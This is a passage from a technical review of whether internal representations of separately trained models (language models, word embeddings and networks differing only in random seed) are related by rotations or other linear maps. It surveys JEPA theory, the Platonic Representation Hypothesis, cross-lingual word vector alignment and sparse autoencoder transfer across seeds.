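Real models do not make identical predictions, however, and a direction that barely affects the predictions could be stretched a great deal without changing them much. The theorem also covers only the last representation, while researchers usually apply probes and steering vectors to middle layers.

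Some other objectives rule out stretching directly. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from pairs of related inputs, such as two captions of one photograph, by giving both members of a pair similar vectors. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, analyse encoders f that minimise the average of

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

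over such pairs, subject to the vectors having mean zero and the identity matrix as their covariance. The constraint stops the encoder from giving everything the same vector. It also forbids stretching, since a stretched axis would no longer have variance one, while a rotation changes neither the distances nor the covariance.

Balestriero and LeCun prove that two such encoders, trained separately on images and on text, for example, differ by a single rotation. They treat the world as a finite list of states and assume that:

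- every image or text determines its state exactly;
- the training pairs of both encoders link the same states equally often;
- both encoders reach the best possible solution for unlimited data;
- this solution is unique up to a rotation.

Under the first two assumptions, the encoders are solving the same problem expressed in two ways, so they have the same solutions. The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, which Balestriero and LeCun derive from the graph that joins two states whenever a training pair links them. The best encoder with k coordinates uses the k leading eigenvectors of this graph's normalised adjacency matrix, excluding the constant one. Their span is unique only if the kth eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next.

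Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that this condition fails in the case that motivates the theorem. If each view determines its state, two views of one scene have the same state, so no pair links two different states. All the eigenvalues are then one, and every encoder that satisfies the constraint is optimal. Li's smallest case has one coordinate and three equally likely states, say a cat, a dog and a car. One encoder could give them the values 1.22, −1.22 and 0, and another 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Both have mean zero, variance one and zero training loss, but only the first gives cats and dogs different values. In one dimension the only orthogonal change is a flip of sign, which doesn't turn one encoder into the other.

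The theorem still holds, because it assumes uniqueness. But it requires pairs that link different, related scenes, so its claim is narrower than saying that two views of one scene are enough. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) also proves a result for pairs of different, related states, but without a finite list of states. It assumes that the world's hidden variables are Gaussian and that the two states in a pair are correlated but not equal, and shows that the best encoder recovers the variables up to a rotation. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem doesn't cover real captions anyway, as they acknowledge, because a caption describes only part of a photograph.

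Their experiments support the idea that the choice of pairs matters. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained on the texts of 940 million web images, shared 18.4% of its nearest neighbours with the image model DINOv2, compared with 15.4% for the language model Qwen2.5-72B. However, shared neighbours are a weaker form of agreement than matching up to a rotation.

The theorem's guarantee does not cover language models. Balestriero and LeCun treat next-token prediction as a JEPA in which each pair is the beginning of a document and its continuation. The two parts share wording and style as well as subject, so the model may use dimensions to encode features of the text that no image model represents.

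After a small change to a JEPA, theory may also no longer predict that two networks differ only by a rotation. Many JEPAs pass the first vector through a learned predictor p before comparing it with the second. Zhang and colleagues note that a loss of zero then stays zero when f is replaced by Af and p(z) by A p(A⁻¹z), for any invertible A, so theory predicts only a linear map. More generally, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, argue that the data alone don't guarantee that two models share Euclidean distances, so when they do, the shared loss is responsible.

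### The optimiser and the coordinate axes

Some coordinates of the residual stream stand out by a wide margin. In the 200-million-parameter model of *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer occasionally took extreme values. If the basis were arbitrary, a model's features should point in random directions and no coordinate should stand out.

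Elhage, Lasenby and Olah measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution and is higher when extreme values are common. Randomly oriented features should produce roughly Gaussian coordinates. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

They then tested possible causes of the outliers. Removing the basis-dependent parts of LayerNorm left the outliers in place. Next, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the computation inside the layers. It learned just as well, but the extreme values disappeared from the stream and appeared in the basis in which the layers computed. This suggested that Adam was the cause, because it rescales each coordinate separately and so treats the stored axes differently from all other directions.

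Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred axes. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent, although gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The result is convincing for a very small model, but nobody has run an equally direct test on a model of modern size.

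The finding is about the axes of a single model and is compatible with any relation between two models. Rotating a model's activations changes their kurtosis but not the distances or angles between them. Two models could therefore be exact rotated copies of each other or have quite different geometries, whether or not they have outlier coordinates.

A map between models from separate pretraining runs has to mix coordinates. If Adam lined up every feature with an axis, two models might differ only by a reordering and some sign flips, a far smaller set of maps than the rotations. But for pairs such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, Sweeney found that the best map of this kind predicted held-out activations worse than a constant guess would, and that only 0.5–3.1% of the coordinates had a stable partner in the other model.

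### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024) proposes a reason why two models with different weights and training data would arrange concepts alike. Under this hypothesis, all models learn from data from the same world, and as they grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of it, even when one learns from images and another from text.

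Murphy and Brostow conjecture that rotations work because the models recover the same relations among concepts. If two models recovered exactly the same relations, their Gram matrices would agree up to scale, so their representations would differ by at most a rotation and a scale factor. They don't test the conjecture, and it depends on what "the same relations" means.

The original evidence was that more capable language models are more similar to vision models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the comparison on 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of models. They identified two biases that favour large models. Width inflates CKA and similar measures, and reporting only the best-matching pair of layers favours deep models because they have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, they shuffled the images against the captions,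 repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of layers, and counted only similarity above what shuffled data would normally give.

The correction removed most of the trend in global measures. The correlation between similarity and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for the Procrustes distance. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by the share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Even among close neighbours, the distances didn't match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours.

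Two representations can agree on nearest neighbours and still differ by more than a rotation. Points on a line at 0, 1 and 3 have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1 and 10, but no combination of rotation and rescaling maps one set to the other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) similarly reports that alignment weakens at both local and global scales as the required agreement becomes stricter.

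This criticism is about a trend across vision and language models, and doesn't show that global agreement is always absent. Two language models have much more in common than a vision model and a language model do. Among the language models that Murphy and Brostow compared, the cosines between words matched far better than chance, even across model families.

Larger models might become more alike, or only easier to map onto one another. Hoy and colleagues separated these possibilities in their astronomy data by measuring shared neighbours before and after fitting a ridge map. In all five model families, the overlap grew faster with model size after the map than before it, by about 0.7 percentage points more for each tenfold increase in parameters. Scale improved linear recoverability more clearly than it improved the match between the original geometries. The effect is small, and it was weaker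 in the opposite direction between the two surveys, so it may not hold for language models.

### Shared attributes with different weights

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes an explanation for why an object might have the same neighbours in two models even when the distances differ. It treats an object's vector as noise plus a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute the object has. The object's attributes are the same for every model, but the directions and weights vary.

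If the attribute directions are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of two objects depends mainly on the attributes they share. Suppose cats and dogs are both animals and pets, while wolves are wild animals. Model A gives each attribute weight 1, and model B does the same except that "pet" has weight 2. In both models the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog. But the cosine between cat and wolf is 0.50 in A and 0.32 in B, so no rotation maps A onto B, although doubling the "pet" axis does.

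On this account, a rotation is the right map when the attribute weights also match across the models. When they don't, the map needs to stretch the space along the attribute directions. If the weights vary from object to object, or there are many more attributes than dimensions, even a linear map may be only approximate.

Bangachev and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features often agree across models better than the activations they come from. Common words also align better than rare ones, as one would expect if noise from limited data obscures a shared structure. But when Hoy and colleagues fitted a ridge map to both sparse features and the original embeddings, they found no such advantage for sparse features. The overlap was 3.3% for sparse features and 4.2% for the embeddings.

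The idea of differing weights fits Murphy and Brostow's language models fairly well. They tried a map that evens out the source's spread, rotates, and then restores the target's spread. It scored 0.77 on the side effects of steering in late layers, closing most of the gap between the plain rotation and ridge. So most of what ridge added there was a rescaling that can be computed from each model separately.

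### Which arguments predict a rotation

| Argument | Predicted relation between two models | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm symmetry | none | applies to each model separately |
| Cross-entropy training | linear map; a rotation if the last layer is normalised | identical predictions; last layer only |
| JEPA that compares whitened vectors directly | rotation | same links between states, unique optimum |
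| JEPA with a learned predictor | linear map | loss close to zero |
| Adam's preferred axes | none | applies to each model separately |
| Platonic convergence of all relations | rotation with one scale | inner products agree up to scale |
| Convergence of neighbours only | neither | |
| Shared attributes | linear map; a rotation if the weights agree | nearly perpendicular attributes, not too many of them |

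No theorem covered here guarantees even a linear map between the middle layers of language models, where most safety tools operate. The best reason to expect a rotation is that the two models may have learned nearly the same relations with nearly the same weights. Whether they have must be measured for each pair of models.

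## Distant languages, differing corpora and too little training

Word vectors provide the longest record of where rotations fail. Most of it dates from 2018 to 2022 and concerns static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. The usual experiment uses 300-dimensional vectors and measures accuracy as the share of about 1,500 test words whose nearest target word after the mapping is a correct translation.

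### Near-zero scores in 2018

In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tested a method by Conneau and colleagues that needs no translations. It searches for a linear map that makes the mapped source vectors hard to tell apart from target vectors, takes the closest matches as a provisional dictionary, and runs a Procrustes fit on them. Because the method uses only the shapes of the two spaces, it assumes that those shapes are similar.

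They first checked this assumption with nearest-neighbour graphs, in which each word is a node and edges join words to their closest neighbours. If two spaces had the same shape, a set of English words and their translations would be connected in the same way. The graphs differed for the ten most frequent English words and their German translations, and for the ten most frequent nouns. Only one of ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations gave matching graphs.

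The graph test is very strict, since a single changed neighbour can make two graphs differ. Søgaard and colleagues therefore introduced a graded measure based on the graph's Laplacian, L = D − A. The matrix A has a 1 for every pair of joined words, and D lists each word's number of edges on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of L summarise how the graph is connected and don't depend on the order of the words. For each graph, one finds how many of the largest eigenvalues make up 90% of the total, and takes the smaller of the two counts as k. The measure is

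Δ = (λ₁ − λ′₁)² + … + (λₖ − λ′ₖ)²

For example, three words joined in a chain give the eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, while three words all joined to one another give 3, 3 and 0. Here k is 2 and Δ is 0 + 4 = 4. Δ is zero for identical graphs but also for some pairs of different graphs, so a low value doesn't prove that two spaces match.

The table below compares the method's accuracy with that of a simple alternative, a Procrustes fit on words spelled identically in both languages, such as names.

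| Languages | Accuracy without translations | Accuracy with identically spelled words | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% | 6.61 |
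| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% | 7.33 |

Søgaard and colleagues suspected that grammar was the cause, because Finnish and Estonian use word endings for much of what English expresses with separate words. The method does work between Finnish and Estonian, which resemble each other.

Across the eight pairs, accuracy without translations tended to be lower when Δ was larger, with a correlation of about −0.89. That is a strong relationship, but it rests on eight points, and Δ came from samples of only ten words. The correlation between Δ and accuracy with identically spelled words was weaker, with a magnitude of 0.69. So Δ predicted whether the method would work without translations better than it predicted how well a rotation would do once it had some word pairs.

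The kind of text mattered as much as the language. Søgaard and colleagues trained vectors on 1.1 million sentences each from parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents. English and Spanish vectors aligned well when both came from the same kind of text, but accuracy was close to zero when the kinds differed.

The training algorithm mattered too. The English–Spanish result of 81.9% used vectors from skip-gram, which learns to predict a word's neighbours from the word. When the Spanish vectors came from CBOW, which predicts the word from its neighbours, accuracy fell to 0, even though these vectors did about as well as the skip-gram vectors on tests of Spanish word similarity. Changing other settings while keeping skip-gram for both languages lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

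### Failing to find the pairs

A score near zero can have three quite different causes:

- The spaces have different shapes even after good training, so no rotation fits them well.
- One of the spaces is poorly trained, so its vectors are partly noise.
- A good rotation exists, but the method doesn't find the pairs it needs to fit it.

The 2018 experiments do not separate these causes. Separating them matters because paired inputs are easy to get for two language models, so a failure to find pairs is weak evidence about such models.

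Many of the most dramatic results occurred because methods failed to find word pairs. Using a few identically spelled words raised English–Finnish accuracy from 0.1% to 28% with the same vectors. With different random starts, the original method also reached accuracy close to that for Turkish on Finnish, Estonian and Greek in about one run in ten, so a usable map must have existed. Training the Finnish vectors on a much larger corpus of 1.7 billion words left accuracy at zero, so the failure was not simply due to a lack of text.

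Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018) provide the clearest evidence on differing algorithms in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* They removed language differences by aligning English with English, using two separate samples of Wikipedia and five training algorithms. The method without known pairs scored at least 99.2% when both sides used the same algorithm, and 0% for all ten combinations of different algorithms. But a Procrustes fit on 5,000 known pairs scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on those ten combinations.

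English–Spanish alignment under CBOW therefore probably also fails because the method doesn't find the matching word pairs. However, near-perfect accuracy only means that the right word is nearest after the rotation, and the distances between words could still differ considerably between the two embedding spaces.

Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, repeated the comparison at a larger scale, with 15 languages in all 210 directions. They used a more robust method than Conneau and colleagues' and scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a test word 1 if the correct translation is the nearest, 1/2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. Without known translations, the method failed in 87 directions, including all those from Korean or Thai. With 500 or 1,000 known pairs, it failed in none. From Korean to Turkish, 1,000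 pairs raised the score from 0 to 0.28. A small dictionary also fixed the failed alignments between different kinds of text. *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning* (2019) also concludes that known pairs matter most when the languages are distant or the corpora differ.

Even with 5,000 known pairs, the average score was 0.36 from Bulgarian, 0.24 from Basque and 0.15 from Thai. Dictionary size cannot explain these differences, so the remaining explanations are the shape of the spaces and the quality of the training.

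Some evidence also suggests that a pure rotation was too rigid. On length-normalised vectors with 5,000 pairs, rotation alone averaged 0.201. Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues also tried centring the vectors, evening out their spread before the rotation, restoring it afterwards, and reweighting the axes. This raised the average to 0.286 and improved 208 of the 210 directions. Most of these steps stretch the space, but centring does not, and it may account for part of the gain.

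### Measuring the difference in shape

*Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces* (Patra, Moniz and colleagues, 2019) uses the Gromov–Hausdorff distance to measure how far two spaces are from being isometric. This is the largest distance from any word in either language to the nearest word in the other, after a distance-preserving map has aligned the two spaces as closely as possible. Computing it exactly is infeasible, so the paper uses a lower bound, which compares the distances at which clusters of words merge in each space as one gradually joins points that lie further apart.

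For the 5,000 most frequent words, the distance from English was 0.17 for French, 0.20 for Spanish, 0.44 for Russian, 0.50 for Hindi and 0.92 for Korean. Russian and Ukrainian were only 0.18 apart. The absolute correlation between these distances and accuracy was 0.87 for a method that used no translations and 0.73–0.76 for three methods that did. The eigenvalue measure had weaker correlations, at 0.61 and 0.49–0.52 respectively. As in the 2018 data, both measures were better at predicting whether a method can find translation pairs than how well it does once it has them.

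Patra and colleagues then replaced the orthogonality requirement with a penalty that grows as WᵀWx moves away from x. The penalty is zero for an orthogonal W, but W can become less orthogonal if that improves accuracy. Compared with a strong competing method, theirs gained 2.4 points for English–Korean and 3.4 for English–Swedish, but only 0.2 for English–Spanish. This pattern would be expected if the distant spaces needed stretching. However, the method also learned from words without known translations, so the looser constraint may not account for all of the gains.

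Relational similarity is a simpler measure that requires known translations. It takes pairs of words, such as *cat* and *dog*, computes the cosine between their vectors in each language, and reports the correlation between the two lists of cosines. (The correlation of 0.76 that Murphy and Brostow found between language models is a measure of this kind.)

| Measure | What it compares | Needs translations | Value for isometric spaces |
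|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue measure Δ | how words connect to their neighbours | no | 0 |
| Gromov–Hausdorff distance | the worst mismatch after the best distance-preserving map | no | 0 |
| Relational similarity | cosines between the same words in each language | yes | 1 |

A perfect relational similarity doesn't guarantee that a rotation will fit exactly. If the pairwise cosines among three words are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in one language and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 among their translations in the other, the correlation is 1, but no rotation can map one set of words onto the other because rotations preserve cosines.

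### One map or many

A rotation, like any other linear map, applies the same transformation to every region of the space. Nakashole and Flauger (2018), in *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, tested whether a single linear map is enough. For English–German, they chose seven anchor words, including *multivitamins*, *dinosaur* and *copenhagen*, and defined each anchor's neighbourhood as the words whose vectors had a cosine of at least 0.5 with it. They fitted a separate linear map to each neighbourhood and a global map to all of them. They counted a translation as correct if it was among the ten words nearest to the mapped vector.

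The map fitted around *multivitamins* scored 68% on its own neighbourhood and 67% around *antibiotic*, but only 15% around *dinosaur*. A map fitted around *dinosaur* itself scored 77% there, and the global map scored 63%. Maps resembled each other less the further apart their neighbourhoods were. Nakashole and Flauger concluded that the true relation between the languages is non-linear.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because two local maps could differ a great deal even if a single linear map related the two languages. The vectors of words around one anchor have similar directions, so they barely constrain the map in other directions. Comparing local maps with the global map is fairer, and the local maps have an uneven advantage in that comparison. In the Portuguese and Swedish experiments, they gained 24 to 33 points over the global map around personal names such as *giovannini*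 and *kristoffersen*. Around the other anchors, the difference ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 5.

Nakashole and Flauger also found that their maps had a norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of around 33, compared with about 17 for an orthogonal matrix of the same dimensions. But a rotation that also enlarges the whole space by a factor of 1.9 would have about the same norm, so this figure alone doesn't show that the maps distort shape.

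Researchers responded to such findings with more flexible maps. *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (2020) lists methods that combine several linear maps and others that make the mapping non-linear by passing the vectors through autoencoders.

### Are the languages to blame?

*Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (Ormazabal et al., 2019) tested whether Finnish and English are too different to share a structure, in which case no training method could give them matching spaces. It compared two ways of training word vectors on the same translated texts. Joint training uses a word's vector to predict the neighbours of its translation as well as its own neighbours. The other method trains the two languages separately, then aligns them without using any known translation pairs.

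For Finnish–English, joint training reached an accuracy of 65.2%, compared with 26.3% for separate training and mapping. The eigenvalue measure was 28.9 for the joint spaces and 115.9 for the separate ones. These values come from graphs of 10,000 words, so they aren't comparable with the 2018 figures. The differences were much smaller for German–English, where accuracy was 70.6% with joint training and 65.3% with separate training and mapping, and the eigenvalue measures were 32.8 and 39.4. All four language pairs in the study had about the same eigenvalue measure after joint training.

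So the Finnish language doesn't prevent a good match. But the accuracy figures exaggerate the problem with mapping, because joint training had word-by-word translations of the whole corpus and the mapping method had none. The eigenvalue measure avoids this flaw because it requires no translation pairs, and it shows that the separately trained spaces did differ more in shape than the jointly trained ones. Poor training may have contributed, since the English side of the Finnish corpus had only 55 million words, compared with about 500 million for German.

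### Too little text and too little training

The most important correction came from Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, who had reported the 2018 failures. Their 2020 paper, *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, points out that languages unlike English also tend to have much less training text. The accuracy of mapping from English to another language had a correlation of 0.72 with the size of that language's Wikipedia. Earlier work could easily have mistaken a lack of data for a difference between languages.

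To separate the two, they trained Spanish, Arabic and Japanese vectors on samples of different sizes and aligned them with fully trained English ones. In all three languages, accuracy and relational similarity rose as the amount of text grew, and likewise when the full corpus was used and only the length of training increased. For Spanish, accuracy on frequent words levelled off after one or two million sentences, but accuracy on rarer words kept improving up to about ten million.

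They also aligned English with English, which removes any effect of language differences. One side was fully trained, and the other had less text or less training. Accuracy reached 100% for frequent words only once the smaller corpus had one million sentences, and for infrequent words only once it had five million. Most low-resource languages have smaller Wikipedias than that.

The next comparison was between Spanish and Quechua, a language with a tiny Wikipedia. With full Wikipedias, mapping from English gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.572 for Spanish and 0.066 for Quechua. Cutting Spanish to the same amount of text as Quechua lowered its score to 0.037, compared with 0.054 for Quechua. This shows that too little text is enough to cause failure. It leaves open whether Quechua would align as well as Spanish if it had more text, because both languages scored near the bottom of the scale when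 the amounts of text were equal.

The comparison with Basque is more informative, because the scores stay well above zero. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard equalised the amount of text, then the topics, and finally the grammar, by reducing every word to its dictionary form:

| Training text | Spanish | Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Same amount of text | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
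| Same amount and topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| Same amount and topics, dictionary forms only | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

The controls reduced the gap by more than half, but about 70% of that reduction came from the last step, which removes a difference between the languages rather than in the data. That step narrowed the gap by making the Spanish results worse rather than the Basque results better. The Basque results therefore support a weaker conclusion than the Quechua results. The amount and topics of the text explain some of the gap, word endings explain more, and almost half remains unexplained.

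Differences in the training text explain more of the gap for some languages than for others. Equalising the amount and topics of the text reduced the gap between Spanish and Galician from 0.068 to almost zero. For Bengali and Tamil, which form their words very differently, the same control only reduced the gap from 0.101 to 0.065, and using dictionary forms brought it down to 0.031.

They also found that relational similarity between Spanish and English kept rising after translation accuracy had stopped improving. This is relevant to tools that depend on a direction, because two spaces can be good enough for translation while their geometry still differs in ways that further training would reduce.

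### Changing the spaces instead of the map

If the spaces differ in shape, one can alter them before aligning them. Cao and Zhao (2021), in *Word Embedding Transformation for Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Lexicon Induction*, found that English and French vectors have about the same spread along their main axes, but that Chinese and Japanese vectors have a much larger spread along the first axis. A rotation cannot correct this difference, so they rotated each space onto its own main axes, rescaled the axes to match their spreads, and then applied an existing alignment method that uses no translations.

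Accuracy rose from 0 to 39.5% for English–Chinese, from 0.1% to 46.4% for English–Vietnamese and from 0 to 23.7% for English–Thai. For Spanish, German and French, it changed by less than half a percentage point. Patra and colleagues list 42.7% for an ordinary rotation fitted to known English–Chinese pairs on the same benchmark, so the rescaling probably helped more with finding pairs than with the final fit.

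*IsoVec*, by Marchisio and colleagues, intervenes earlier and trains the vectors to be easy to align. It keeps a finished English space fixed and trains the other language on a combined loss,

loss = (1 − β) × skip-gram loss + β × mismatch with English

where β sets how much weight the match gets. The mismatch can be any differentiable measure of the difference in shape. One version fits a rotation to known translations during training and penalises the distances that remain. Another needs no translations and instead compares the sorted list of cosines among the 2,000 most frequent words in each language.

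When the training data was similar on both sides, the benefit was small. With known translations, the best version raised accuracy from 15.2% to 16.9% for Bengali and from 14.4% to 17.1% for Ukrainian, with almost no change for Tamil. The gains were larger when the English vectors came from a different program and from web pages instead of news. Accuracy then rose from 10.5% to 15.5% for Bengali and from 10.0% to 17.3% for Ukrainian. Without translations, accuracy rose from 0 to about 13% for both. So someone who can still influence the training, at least, can avoid a good part of the damage from differing corpora.

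One of their baselines also shows that training on more text can make spaces harder to match without known translations. With about a hundred times more English news text, a fit that used known translations improved from 13.6% to 16.0% for Bengali. But a fit without them fell from 11.9% to 5.9% for Bengali and from 4.4% to zero for Ukrainian. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that the additional text may have changed the English space so much that it no longer resembled the poorly trained Bengali and Ukrainian ones.

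Their results also cast doubt on the measures of shape. For the spaces trained with known translations, pooled across the three languages, a larger Gromov–Hausdorff distance went with higher accuracy (correlation 0.79), the opposite of what was expected. One reason is that the Tamil spaces had the smallest distances from English but the lowest accuracy. Within Ukrainian and within Tamil, higher relational similarity went with lower accuracy (correlation −0.54 in each). These measures can distinguish Spanish from Korean, but they are unreliable for choosing between two similar versions of a space.

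### Work since 2022

*How Good is BLI as an Alignment Measure* (Wickramasinghe and de Silva, 2025) questions whether word translation is a fair test of alignment. A highly inflected language has many forms of each word, but the test dictionary may list only one, so the test counts a map as wrong when it finds the right word with a different ending. The paper proposes comparing word stems when there is no exact match, and removing foreign words from the target vocabulary before the search. Some of the low scores for languages such as Finnish and Basque may therefore reflect the test rather than the geometry of the embeddings.

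The earlier pattern persists in their results even with known translation pairs. A Procrustes fit with a correction for hubness scored 81.4% from English to Spanish, 47.3% to Turkish, 20.4% to Sinhala and 16.7% to Tamil. They got the best results for most language pairs by combining aligned word vectors with a multilingual model, which learns a single space for many languages during training.

Because of such models, researchers align separate word vectors less often, but they still use rotations where text is scarce. *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages* (2026) uses an orthogonal map between word vectors to help add new vocabulary to a language model. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applies the Procrustes fit to word vectors from language models to look for words with no equivalent in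 another language.

Having too little text still has an effect when languages share a model. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) examines 30 languages in nine language models and finds that, in many layers, the less training data a language has, the more tightly its representations crowd together. But Amharic behaved differently from other languages with similar amounts of text. The paper attributes this to Amharic's script, since Amharic shares no word pieces with the other languages in the study.

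## Networks that differ only in their random seed

Two networks that differ only in their random seed avoid most of the problems seen with word vectors. They share an architecture and training data, so there is no distant language or differing corpus, and paired inputs are easy to get. In Hartmann and colleagues' tests, two sets of English word vectors aligned almost perfectly when the same algorithm produced both. A rotation should therefore work well between seeds. If it cannot transfer a tool between these networks, it is unlikely to do so between models that differ more.

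### From matching neurons to rotating the stream

In 2015, Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues tried to pair individual neurons across separately trained networks by correlating their activity. Some neurons had one clear partner, while others matched only as groups that spanned a shared subspace, according to *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026).

Other researchers aligned the networks' weights. Reordering the neurons in an ordinary hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the network's output, so two networks might differ mainly in the order of their neurons. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth et al., 2023) searched for the reordering that brings two networks' weights closest together. For some image classifiers, averaging the aligned weights then produced a network that worked about as well as either original. Reordering is not generally enough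 to align residual streams, because a model can use any rotated set of axes there.

Moschella and colleagues (2022) avoided fitting a map at all. Their *relative representations* replace each activation h with its cosines to the activations a₁, …, aₖ of a fixed set of anchor inputs:

r(h) = (cos(h, a₁), …, cos(h, aₖ))

Rotating or rescaling the whole space doesn't change these cosines. If two networks differ only in that way, their lists are identical, and a classifier trained on one network's lists works on the other's. These lists suit components trained on them from scratch. An existing steering vector is in its own model's coordinates, so it still needs an explicit map to work in the other network.

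### One rotation per pair of seeds

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested orthogonal maps on two kinds of transformer. One was a 104,000-parameter model with a 64-dimensional residual stream, trained to match brackets. The other was Pythia-70m, a language model with 71 million parameters and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Nine versions of Pythia-70m with different seeds are public. They probably differ in the order of their training data as well as their starting weights, since EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection lists separately shuffled data for each seed.

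McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed, applied it unchanged to the activations of another, and measured the explained variance:

EV = 1 − (squared reconstruction error) / (total variance of the activations)

An EV of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the mean activation gives an EV of 0. McCann then fitted a Procrustes rotation to the two seeds' activations on the same text, rotated the second seed's activations into the first seed's coordinates, and repeated the test.

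| Model | EV, autoencoder unchanged | EV after one rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket model, independent starts | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 |
| Pythia-70m | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

The ranges cover different points in the network. Without a rotation, the average EV for Pythia was negative at all the later points. The paper doesn't mention testing the rotation on held-out text, but overfitting can't explain much of the recovery, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has about 131,000 free parameters and McCann collected about 33 million activation values from 65,536 tokens.

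These scores are weak evidence that the rotation matched individual features, because the autoencoder reconstructs almost anything with the right overall spread. McCann gave it Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the bracket model's activations, and EV was still 0.94 to 0.98, even though such noise contains none of the model's features. Most of the recovery therefore shows only that the rotation lined up the main axes of the two sets of activations. McCann reports no such baseline for Pythia. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar problem in artificial data with known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

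A stricter test is whether individual features fire on the same inputs. McCann ran the same text through two seeds, encoded both sets of activations with the first seed's autoencoder, and correlated how strongly each feature fired. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 without a rotation to 0.25–0.44 with one. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. In the bracket model, the average after rotation was 0.27–0.74, while comparing a seed with itself gave at least 0.96.

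McCann used the same autoencoder for both models, so differences between autoencoders cannot explain the gap. The spaces may differ by a stretch, or one model may have features that the other lacks. Small errors could also push weakly active features below their activation threshold. A ridge map fitted to the same pairs would have helped separate these causes, but McCann does not report one.

McCann's description of networks trained from different seeds as computing the same function in rotated coordinates is roughly right for their outputs, but their internal computation differs more. In bracket models that shared their input and output weights, McCann aligned the weights as closely as possible, then used one network to predict how much removing each of ten components would damage another. The correlation between predicted and actual damage was only 0.52–0.69.

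### The puzzle of the matching decoders

McCann also compared the decoder directions of autoencoders trained separately on Pythia models with different seeds, without applying any rotation. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91–0.93. Cosines this high should be impossible if the two models' coordinates differ by a random rotation. The best cosine between a given vector and m random directions in d dimensions is about √(2 ln m / d), which is 0.18 for 4,096 features in 512 dimensions.

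An autoencoder's decoder has to rebuild the same activations that its encoder reads, so both work in the same coordinates. This contradicts McCann's explanation that the decoders agree across seeds while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. If the seeds share features up to a rotation, the second decoder's directions are rotated copies of the first's. They could match the originals at 0.9 only if the rotation mapped the whole dictionary nearly onto itself, which a random rotation does not do.

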